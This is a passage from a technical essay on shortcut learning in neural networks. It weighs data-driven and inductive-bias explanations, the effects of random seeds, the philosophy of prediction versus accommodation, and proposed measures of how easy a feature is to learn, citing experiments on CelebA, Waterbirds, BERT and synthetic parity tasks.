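A preference for small norms also helps explain the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues in which the largest models did badly on the exceptions. They had found the same pattern in two image datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is whether the person is blond, and few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, the label is the kind of bird, and the background usually matches it. They divided each dataset into groups by label and spurious attribute, and gave every group the same total weight in the loss. Worst-group error is the error rate in the group where the model does worst.

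| Task | Models | Lowest worst-group error | Worst-group error of models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet10, widths from 1 to 96 | 25.6%, at width 1 | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Logistic regression on 1 to 10,000 random features | 26.6%, with 90 features | 42.4% at best |

Average error improved with size in both tasks. A small model cannot memorise the heavily weighted exceptions, so it has to learn a rule that works for them. Sagawa and colleagues use a linear model to argue that large models tend to memorise as few examples as possible because of the preference for small norms. The squared norm of a rule based on the spurious feature grows with the number of exceptions. For a rule based on a noisy core feature, it grows with the size of the whole training set, because a fixed share of all examples is too noisy to fit without memorising them.

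The share of exceptions therefore matters a great deal. In the simulation, larger models stopped doing worse once all groups were the same size. Sagawa and colleagues also balanced CelebA by discarding all but 3.4% of the training images. A large model trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on the full set, and its average error was about the same. Giving the exceptions more weight does not have this effect in large linear models, because the max-margin classifier depends on where the examples lie and not on their weight in the loss.

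Later work shows that increasing model size hurts only under some training methods. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that models of every size did badly without extra weight on the exceptions. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary training across several image and language architectures and found that larger models never did worse on the worst group. Pretrained models improved with size on Waterbirds, where ResNet152's worst-group error was about 18% lower than ResNet18's.

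LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million weights. With suitable class balancing, larger models did better on the worst group, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 among models that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse. The right kind depended on the dataset. Discarding images from the larger class helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, where it removed many of the few landbirds photographed over water. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that balancing classes or groups is competitive with more elaborate methods on four such benchmarks. These results fit the view that the data and the training recipe matter most.

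### Inductive bias under another name?

However, both skews depend on tendencies of the optimizer. Many classifiers separate the photographs in the geometric example, and gradient descent approaches the one with the smallest weights. In the statistical example, the ground keeps its influence only because training converges slowly. Both tendencies are inductive biases in the sense defined earlier.

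*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes this case with artificial data containing a core feature that always predicts the label, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time and ten times as large, and 298 noise features. A linear classifier fitted all 1,000 training examples but got fewer than 40% of test examples right when the shortcut was usually wrong. The classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so excess size did not cause the failure.

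Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin preference can produce this failure, and they propose losses that push every example towards the same margin. In this task, only the core feature can give every example the same margin. Four such losses raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% without any change to the data. One of the four is the penalty on confident outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed to counter gradient starvation. The losses also helped on CelebA, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the results of ordinary training varied widely over only two runs.

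A preference for small norms also makes it matter again how easy a feature is to use. Suppose the ground signal in the geometric example is 0.1 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. Using the ground now requires a large weight, so the max-margin classifier gets only about 4% of the hardest photograph's margin from it and classifies that animal correctly on either ground. The ground still matches the label in 95 photographs, so the size of its signal determines whether the shortcut wins. Hermann and colleagues varied this size when they varied availability. The proof by Puli and colleagues also requires a large shortcut feature.

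*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that reliance on a spurious feature can require both a correlation in the data and a bias in the learner. The paper studies linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and measures reliance as the covariance between the true label and the model's output after the core feature is replaced with an unrelated one. Without the penalty, the expected reliance is zero however strong the correlation. With the penalty, a single formula combines the penalty's strength with the covariances in the data, and the reliance is still zero if the core and spurious features are uncorrelated. The reliance therefore can't be divided into a share from the data and a share from the penalty. The conditions for shortcut learning in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) also include both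 a correlation in the data and a spurious feature that is more available than the core one.

### Experiments that could separate the views

Even if data and bias always act together, the two views differ on what will happen when an experimenter changes only one of them. Partly rebalancing the data is a more informative test than balancing it completely, because a background that matches the label half the time doesn't help a classifier, however easy it is to see. Suppose researchers keep the architecture and optimizer fixed and reduce the match between background and label from 95% to 75%. If the data view is right, reliance on the background should fall with the match, and should fall further if the exceptions include hard examples. If ease determines which feature the network uses, reliance should change little as long as the background is still useful and still the easier feature. The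 ten-to-one duplication experiment favours the data view here, and experiments with cropping and augmentation address a similar question about texture bias.

Researchers can also keep the data fixed and vary the training recipe. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that networks trained on coloured digits relied less on colour when the batches were smaller. The statistics of the training set cannot explain that difference. Proponents of the data view can count batch size as part of the recipe, but it is also part of how the optimizer searches, which is inductive bias.

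The views disagree most clearly when the easier feature is the less predictive one. If the training data decides, a network with enough data should use the more predictive feature even if it is complex, whereas if ease decides, the network should use the simple one, as Shah and colleagues' networks did. A defender of the data view could answer that a bent boundary may need larger weights than a straight boundary with the exceptions memorised. That answer still explains the result by the complexity of the feature, which is what Shah and colleagues meant by ease.

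## The view that the principle explains failures only after they are found

Both views so far assume that someone who knew enough about the network and the data could predict which feature the network would rely on. A sceptic can accept this and still object that, in practice, people mostly apply "networks prefer easy features" to failures already found. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, gathered known problems and described them as symptoms of a single cause. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known results "accommodation". The principle could still be true, but the famous failures would then be weak evidence for it, and it would be little help in predicting the next one. The sceptic argues that the word "easy" is too flexible, that too much depends on chance, and that the published failures are a biased sample.

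### Either feature can be called the easy one

Suppose a network learns to tell zebras from giraffes, and either the coat pattern or the outline is enough to identify the animal perfectly. If the network uses the coat, one can say the coat was easier because it covers many pixels and small filters can detect it anywhere on the animal. If the network uses the outline, one can say the outline was easier because it is coarse, low-frequency content, while the coat is fine detail. Researchers have proposed both pixel count and low frequency as marks of an easy feature, so the principle is consistent with either result.

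Agreeing on one measure does not fully solve this, because simplicity can depend on how the inputs are written. Shah and colleagues called a feature simple if one straight cut separates the classes. Suppose each example consists of two numbers, p and q, each either +1 or −1, and let r be their product.

| p | q | r = p × q | Rule A: answer p | Rule B: answer p × q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
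| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

For a network that receives p and q, rule A is simple and rule B is not, because no single straight line separates B's answers. If the network receives r and q instead, it has the same information, since p = r × q. But rule B is now "answer r", which needs only one line, and rule A is now "answer r × q", which no single line can separate.

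The idea of ease still makes sense because a real network receives its inputs in one particular form, but a feature can be called easy only for a specified network and input format. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) likewise concludes that the bias in modern networks depends on design choices, especially the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input.

Some definitions of an easy feature nearly guarantee that networks will prefer it. Hermann and colleagues define a feature's availability as the factors that make a model more likely to use it than statistics alone would predict, so networks overuse available features by definition. Their experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the size of the signal before training, and the networks could have ignored it. Chang and colleagues list several earlier measures of simplicity bias, including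 the difference in accuracy on spurious and invariant features. Using that difference to explain why networks rely on spurious features would be circular.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought it circular to explain a fact by a theory when that fact is the only reason to believe the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) objects that explaining a fact is different from being supported by it, so the reasoning is not circular. On this view, a researcher may infer from a network's use of the ground that the ground was the easier feature, as long as "easier" means something others could check separately.

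Such separate checks exist, but one of them is not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that its measure of availability rises as the shortcut agrees more often with the true label, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. The measure also cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns later than another one.

Researchers can also vary the bias on purpose, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) did in networks with tanh activations, where larger random starting weights weaken the preference for simple functions. Networks with the weaker preference generalised significantly worse when the target function was simple, and all the networks did poorly when it was very complex. Other measures of complexity gave similar results in the paper, which suggests that researchers have less freedom to pick a measure that fits the outcome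 than the zebra example implies. However, these experiments tested how well networks generalise, not which of two competing features they use.

### What changes when only the seed changes

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.25 per day. Yet the model predicts that about 15% of people will be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 36% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the resulting curve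 depended on the starting value of D.

In a neural network, the random seed plays a similar role. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

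This supports the sceptic less than it seems to. Two standard deviations either side of 19.7% is roughly 15% to 25%, so nearly every copy lost at least 50 points. The seed shifted accuracy by a few points, but something all the copies shared caused the collapse. The test also doesn't show which features the networks used.

Their experiment with BERT measured reliance on a specific shortcut. They pretrained the large version of the model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy (trained it further) 20 times to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. The scores of all 100 resulting models agreed well with human scores, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

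D'Amour and colleagues then checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". They did this for many professions and correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of workers in each profession in the United States who are women. A model that did not associate professions with gender should have a correlation of about zero. The 100 models had correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. On another task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy varied only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the gender correlations ran from 0.26 to 0.51. That spread is about as wide as the spread earlier researchers had found between different types of model.

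D'Amour and colleagues conclude that architectures do not force models to learn shortcuts, and that a stress test result applies to one trained model, not to its architecture. Still, all the correlations were positive. A forecaster who predicted that the models would use the stereotype as a shortcut would have been right about all 100, but any prediction of how strongly they used it would have been wrong for many of them. The experiment shows how stable a shortcut is across seeds, but not whether ease of learning explains the shortcut, because nobody measured how easy the stereotype was to learn.

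The seed mattered much more in an earlier experiment. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but neither of which implies the other.

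All 100 copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the random batching of the training examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that one group used syntax with some success, while the rest nearly ignored word order. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions are equally attractive to a learner with weak biases, which is nearly the opposite of a strong preference for the easy rule.

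*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) later confirmed that the effect can be large. Changing the starting weights or the order of the data did not affect ordinary accuracy, but it changed out-of-distribution accuracy by over 90% in the most extreme case. The size of the effect also depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task, and estimated that accuracy varied between runs with about 100 times greater variance for the larger model. D'Amour and colleagues used that larger model, so some of the spread they found may be specific to it.

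Ease can still influence which feature a network learns when the random seed also matters, just as loading a die makes a six more likely without determining each roll. The theory of Valle Pérez and colleagues describes a bias of this kind. In the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles, the bias was apparently so strong that all four types of network ignored the vehicles. Such a bias is testable if its proponents predict how many runs in 100 will use the shortcut.

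### The cases that nobody reports

A network that detects the hospital instead of pneumonia is memorable, but researchers usually have no reason to write about a network that could have used the hospital and learned to recognise pneumonia instead. Suppose that 1,000 datasets contain an easy spurious feature and that networks rely on it in 300 of them. If researchers publish 90% of those failures and 2% of the other cases, readers will see 270 failures and 14 successes. The principle will seem to hold about 95% of the time, although it actually holds 30% of the time.

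Nobody knows the real publication rates for shortcuts, but evidence from other research areas suggests that such filtering can be severe. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of results were positive in standard papers, compared with 44% in Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviewed research using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and similar problems. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 reported only positive ones, 12 reported both positive and negative ones, and none reported only negative ones.

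In those papers, though, a positive result usually means that a new method worked. In research on shortcuts, the publishable result is often that a network failed, so the figures don't apply directly. Shortcuts that nobody has tested for are also missing from the record, which biases it in the other direction. The true hit rate could therefore be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

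This problem affects controlled experiments less than collections of failures. Hermann and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut across a grid of availability and predictivity levels, and they reported the linear networks that showed little bias as well as the deeper networks that showed more. But the experimenters built the features they tested, so the results can't show how often ordinary datasets contain an easy spurious feature that networks don't use.

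### When the date of a forecast matters

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is faulty only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which is fitting the accidents in the data along with the real pattern. Because observations are noisy, a good theory will almost never match them perfectly. The record of shortcuts is noisy too, since some of the well-known networks might have learned a different rule with a different random seed. A theory that explained every recorded shortcut would probably fit some accidents.

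The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their example of two scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and then correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all of the data before proposing a theory. If we know both theories and can score them, it doesn't matter who predicted what. The score Hitchcock and Sober use is the Akaike information criterion, in which k is the number of adjustable parameters:

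score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the theory) − k

Suppose there are 20 known cases in which an easier and a harder feature competed. Penny's theory uses one measure of ease throughout and has one adjustable number, the probability that the easier feature wins. It is right in 16 cases, so its score is 16 ln 0.8 + 4 ln 0.2 − 1, or about −11.0. Annie's theory has the same adjustable number plus eight further choices about which measure of ease applies to which kind of task. It is right in 19 cases, and its score is 19 ln 0.95 + ln 0.05 − 9, or about −13.0. Penny's theory scores higher although it fits the known cases less well. (The criterion is meant for larger samples and numerical parameters, so this is only a rough illustration.)

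When we don't know how the theories were built or how many choices went into them, the date of a prediction matters, because Penny's successful predictions are evidence that her theory is not overfitted. This applies to the bare principle that networks prefer easy features, which leaves open which measure of ease to use and how much ease makes up for a given loss of predictivity. With five independent measures, each equally likely to favour either of two features, the chance that at least one favours whichever feature the network used is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%. Real measures overlap, so the true chance is lower, but someone who picks the measure afterwards still has a large advantage. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) criticises hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, in the field more generally.

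Some philosophers think it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, not the timing, adds support. Defenders of the principle can cite the work on low frequencies and on the weight space as reasons of this kind.

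John Worrall's account is less helpful to the principle's defenders. He holds that evidence used to fill in a detail that a theory leaves open supports the completed theory only if there is independent support for its core. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark fringes it produces, but fringes used in this way are not by themselves evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, if researchers decide that texture is easy because a classifier relied on it, that classifier can't also be evidence that networks prefer easy features.

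### Forecasts that would refute this view

A good enough record of forecasts on datasets that nobody had designed to contain a shortcut would refute the sceptic's view. Forecasters would have to publish their measure of ease and their forecasts before training, and some of the forecasts should be that the network will learn the intended feature. Someone would then have to train networks with many seeds on each dataset and report every result.

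The forecasts would also have to beat the simple rule that networks use whichever feature is more predictive, so the best datasets would be ones where the easier feature is less predictive. With 20 such datasets and two candidate features in each, random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 would be hard to explain by chance. A score near 10 would suggest that the chosen measure of ease had no predictive value.

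Existing experiments meet part of this standard. Marty and colleagues correctly predicted the order in which their networks would change features, but the benchmark was partly synthetic. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the value of more specific forecasts in 2019, remarking that knowing which wrong goal an agent will learn helps little. The BERT results suggest that forecasts of a shortcut's strength should give a range across seeds, because a single figure would have been wrong for most of the 100 models.

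## Can ease of learning be measured before training?

Several research groups have proposed measures of how easy a feature is to learn that do not depend on which feature a network ends up using. Some require only an untrained network, while others require training networks on each feature separately. Both kinds can give a fair forecast if they are applied before anyone trains a network on data where the features compete.

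### Reading features from an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested the measure that requires the least computation. They generated Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. It contains 100 versions of every combination, so experimenters can select sets of images in which any chosen feature correlates with the label.

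They passed the images through two standard classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, that still had their random starting weights. They then trained a linear decoder, a single-layer classifier, to identify the colour, shape or texture using only the activity in one of the network's upper layers. The decoder beat chance on all three. It identified colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, did less well on shape, and worst on texture.

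Next, they trained networks on images where two features both predicted the label perfectly. One set of images paired colour with shape, and the other paired shape with texture. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture, in both architectures, which is the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable feature of the pair had become harder to decode than it was before training.

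The measure therefore correctly predicted the winning feature in both pairs, but two pairs from one set of images are little evidence. The outcome, like the measure, was a decoding score, which shows what information a network keeps but not what it bases its answers on.

A second experiment did measure which feature the networks used. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first half carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The second half carried a hard feature that requires a nonlinear combination of the inputs, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Hermann and Lampinen kept the hard feature's match with the label at 90% and varied the easy feature's match from 50% to 100%. They trained five-layer networks on 256 examples and tested them on data where only one of the two features was informative.

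The networks relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor of the label. By the time the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, they preferred it, although the hard feature was still more predictive. The easy feature was also more decodable before training, so decodability predicts this choice correctly. But it would have predicted the same choice when the easy feature matched the label only 50% of the time and was therefore useless. A forecaster also needs to know how much extra ease makes up for a given loss of predictivity, which decodability does not measure.

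The ranking also applies only to the images used to measure it. Hermann and Lampinen note that classifiers trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape, the reverse of the Trifeature order. A forecaster would have to repeat the measurement on each new dataset.

### When every feature is equally predictive

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues made the features equally predictive. They adapted a card-sorting test from neuroscience, using simple shapes from the DSprites image dataset. In training, each of three classes had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any of the four features was enough to classify every image correctly. In testing, the features indicated different classes. For example, a small blue triangle might belong to class 1 by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when graded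 by colour and 33.3% when graded by any other feature.

They trained a fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer, ten times each. All three architectures scored close to 100% when graded by colour. The fully connected network and the transformer ignored the other features, while the ResNet also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When the experimenters left colour out, the networks relied mainly on size. The random seed made little difference, unlike in the BERT experiments.

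To explain this order, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of the ResNet that could learn each feature on its own with less than 1% training error. They also measured each feature's basin of attraction, the region of starting weights from which training leads to a network that uses that feature. They took a network that already used the feature, shifted its weights by a random amount and retrained it on the ambiguous images. The more they could shift the weights without the retrained network switching to another feature, the larger the basin.

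| Feature | Weights needed to learn it alone | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 |

Ranking the features by number of weights gives exactly the order in which the ResNet used them. Anyone could have counted the weights before training a network on the ambiguous images, so the measure is independent of the outcome. However, Scimeca and colleagues used the counts to explain an order they had already observed. Basin size depends on which feature the retrained networks use, so it can't be measured before training.

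The link between the two columns is the theory of Valle Pérez and colleagues that simple functions fill more of the weight space. In this theory, the probability of drawing a function with a complexity of K bits at random is at most proportional to 2^(−aK), for some positive constant a. This upper bound makes complex functions rare but doesn't guarantee that a given simple function is common. In a further check, Scimeca and colleagues found a continuous path of weight settings, all with almost no training error, between a network that used colour and one that used orientation. The networks on this path used colour until close to the orientation end.

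### Extractability in language models

Some features are already easy to read from a pretrained language model when fine-tuning starts, so the model's inductive bias depends on its pretraining. A decoder's accuracy at reading a feature is not enough to reveal that bias. Earlier researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's internal activity with over 90% accuracy, yet fine-tuned copies of BERT often did not use this information when it mattered. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) therefore measured how hard it is to learn to read a feature, as well as whether it can be read at all.

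Their measure is a code length, the number of bits a sender needs to tell a receiver which sentences contain a feature. Both have the same sentences and pretrained model, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits them in blocks. After each block, both train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, the later blocks need few bits and the total is small. Lovering and colleagues divide the spurious feature's total by the core feature's, so a ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract.

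They first tried this on sequences of ten numbers, with a small network that reads one number at a time. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, which measured about 400 bits. The core feature varied between experiments. At first, both features predicted the label perfectly. The experimenters then replaced some training examples with counterexamples that contained only the spurious feature.

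The network learned to use the core feature from 0.1% counterexamples when that feature was whether the sequence contained the number 1, which had a measured description length of about 290 bits. It still failed with a large share of counterexamples when the feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which measured about 398,000 bits. The second figure overstates the shortest possible description, since sending the 200,000 labels uncompressed would take only 200,000 bits. The classifiers had overfitted the early blocks, so using their predictions to encode later blocks took more bits than sending those blocks uncompressed.

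For a more realistic test, Lovering and colleagues used grammars to generate 20 datasets of English sentences. In one, a sentence was acceptable if the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was that the noun just before the verb was singular. They fine-tuned several language models with counterexamples making up 0% to 50% of the training set, and recorded the lowest share at which each model was almost perfect. They predicted that models would need fewer counterexamples when the core feature was relatively easy to extract.

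The forecast was right on the whole, but its accuracy varied by model. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect forecast. Squaring these figures suggests that extractability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in rank for BERT but only a quarter for GPT-2. When the core feature was the easier one, the models learned it even without counterexamples, although nothing in the data then favoured it over the spurious feature. The measure therefore also identified cases in which no shortcut would appear, which partly answers the sceptic.

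However, the predictor and the outcome in this test are not fully independent, so some correlation between them is unsurprising. To measure how hard the core feature was to learn, Lovering and colleagues trained classifiers to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. The outcome was how many spurious-only sentences a model needed before it had learned much the same distinction. They also acknowledge that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

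*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later computed the same measure for GPT-2 trained on rewards instead of labelled examples. In its tasks on toxic language, the ratio ranged from 0.29 to 3.42, and five repeated measurements had a standard deviation of 13% to 20%. With that much noise, the measure can distinguish an easy feature from a hard one but not two features of similar difficulty.

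### Changing ease and leaving predictivity alone

A correlation between ease and use could have some other cause, so a stronger test is to change how easy a feature is to learn and see whether networks change how much they use it. Hermann and colleagues did this in 2023 by amplifying the shortcut's signal. They also hid the core feature behind layers of random nonlinear transformations, which made it harder to recover without changing how often it matched the label. As they expected, networks favoured the feature behind fewer layers.

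To explain why linear networks had shown little of this bias, Hermann and colleagues derived how ease trades off against predictivity in very wide two-layer networks. In their analysis, *a* is the strength of a feature's signal and μ is the distance of each class from the boundary, in standard deviations. They prove that a linear network shows no preference based on *a*. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ. In their data, a feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The ReLU network should therefore favor the less predictive feature once that feature's signal is more than 1.28 / 1.04, or about 1.24, times as strong. The derivation uses an approximate formula for ReLU networks and assumes that the features vary little within each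 class, and it predicts which feature the network favors but not by how much.

Hermann and colleagues then turned to Waterbirds, whose images combine photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water. Nobody had set the availability of the background in these images. As the background matched the label more often in training, networks did worse on mismatched images, and their accuracy fell much faster than a statistically optimal classifier's would. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the background was more available than the bird. Using this conclusion as evidence that networks prefer easy features is circular, because the background's ease was inferred from the networks' reliance on it.

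Their next step avoids the problem. They listed changes that should make the background less available, such as enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background, removing its colour, blurring it and adding noise. They then trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. The networks relied more on the bird, and the changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They had therefore correctly predicted the direction of the effect on fairly realistic images. The evidence is less clean because some of the changes, such as blanking out most of the background, also removed information about whether it showed land or water.

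Blurring made the networks use the background less. This fits poorly with the idea that coarse content is the easy part of an image. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves the coarse content in place, so someone who held that idea might have expected little change.

### The price of a rule in bits

In the compression theory that Marty and colleagues published in March 2026, a network favours the rule with the smallest total:

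total bits = bits for the rule + N × average bits per label to correct its mistakes

N is the number of training examples. If there are two possible labels and a rule is right with probability q, the corrections cost h(q) bits per label on average:

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A coin toss, with q = 0.5, takes a full bit, and a perfect rule takes none. Because this measure expresses ease and predictivity in the same unit, the two can be compared directly, which decodability doesn't allow.

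The benchmark that Marty and colleagues built contains two shortcuts, one simpler than the intended rule and one more complex. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. Each digit is red or green, and the link between colour and label is reversed in one of two groups of images. Colour alone is therefore a simple but imperfect predictor of the label. A column of pixels at the edge of the image carries one of many patterns that reveal the group. A network that memorises all these patterns can combine them with colour to get every label right, but it will fail on images with new patterns.

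Suppose the colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and is right 75% of the time. The digit rule takes 2,000 bits and is right 85% of the time, because some labels are wrong. The pattern rule takes 20,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the rules' errors then takes 0.811, 0.610 and 0 bits per label, respectively. The table gives the total message length for each rule, with the shortest in bold.

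| Training examples | Colour rule | Digit rule | Pattern rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **861** | 2,610 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 16,276 | **14,197** | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 81,178 | 62,984 | **20,000** |

The number of examples at which a more complex rule overtakes a cheaper one is:

N = (difference in rule length) / (difference in correction cost per label)

The digit rule gives a shorter message than the colour rule when N exceeds 1,950 / 0.201, or about 9,700 examples. The pattern rule gives a shorter message than the digit rule above 18,000 / 0.610, or about 29,500. The network should use the intended digit rule only between those two sizes. If colour were right 95% of the time, its corrections would take 0.286 bits per label, fewer than the digit rule's, so the digit rule would never produce the shortest message. The network would switch directly from the colour rule to the pattern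 rule at about 70,000 examples.

The rule lengths in the example are invented, but a real forecast requires measured ones. Marty and colleagues train networks on data in which they have shuffled every feature except one, and they record how well the networks predict new labels as the training set grows. The rule's length is the number of extra bits needed to encode the labels before the network has fully learned the feature, compared with after. Suppose each new label takes 1 bit for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 200, and 0.1 bits from then on. Subtracting the final 0.1 bits from each label gives a rule length of 0.9 × 100 + 0.4 × 200, or 170 bits.

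This is nearly the same procedure that Lovering and colleagues used for language models. In both, a simple rule is one that a network learns from few examples. The theory therefore predicts, roughly, that when data are scarce, a network will rely on a feature that it learns quickly in isolation. That prediction could be false, because networks might behave differently when features compete. The method also needs no information about which feature the network ends up using. Such a code encodes only labels, not the network's weights, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the code's extra length is an upper limit on a description length for the trained weights.

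Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns, then compared the predicted switching points with those of trained networks. The correlation was 0.976, and the predicted values were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee. However, the networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

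This is the most precise forecast of feature choice in the literature so far, because it gives the amount of data at which the choice will change. But the tests covered only small fully connected networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels, because each estimate of a rule's length requires training many networks from scratch. Marty and colleagues also assume in their theory that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, and they expect real tasks to be messier.

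### The same features in two architectures

The compression account implies that more data should help a network learn a complex, accurate rule. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, October 2026) reports conditions in which more data hinders this instead. Its features are parities. The input is a string of bits, half of which matter, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among that half is odd. Changing any one of these bits reverses the label, so a network gains almost nothing from finding only some of the relevant bits. Lengthening the string makes the feature less available, and adding wrong labels makes it less predictive.

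With 8,000 training examples and 10,000 training steps, a fully connected network and a small transformer could both reliably learn parities on strings of 16 bits. Ten times as much data raised the fully connected network's limit to 22 bits, but it made the transformer worse when the number of steps stayed the same. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on 18-bit strings, with the number of steps either fixed at 10,000 or increased in proportion to the data.

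| Training examples | Fixed steps: training | Fixed steps: test | Proportional steps: training | Proportional steps: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With a fixed number of training steps, the transformer memorised 2,400 examples but scored close to chance on new strings. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit the training set in that number of steps. At 8,000 examples the two schedules are identical, so the differences in that row give a rough idea of the noise. Training for longer solved the problem at 18 bits. But at 22 bits, the transformer reached a training accuracy of 90.4% on 24,000 examples and only 77.1% on 240,000, although it trained for ten times as many steps on the larger set. A forecast based on the amount of data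 alone would be wrong here, because the result also depends on how long the network trains.

In one experiment, Paren also made an 8-bit parity that was right 85% of the time compete with another parity of 6 to 12 bits, whose reliability varied from 50% to 100%. With at least 80,000 examples, and more training steps for the transformer, both architectures learned to use the more reliable feature in every case. This fits both the compression account and the view that the training data determines which feature a network learns to use.

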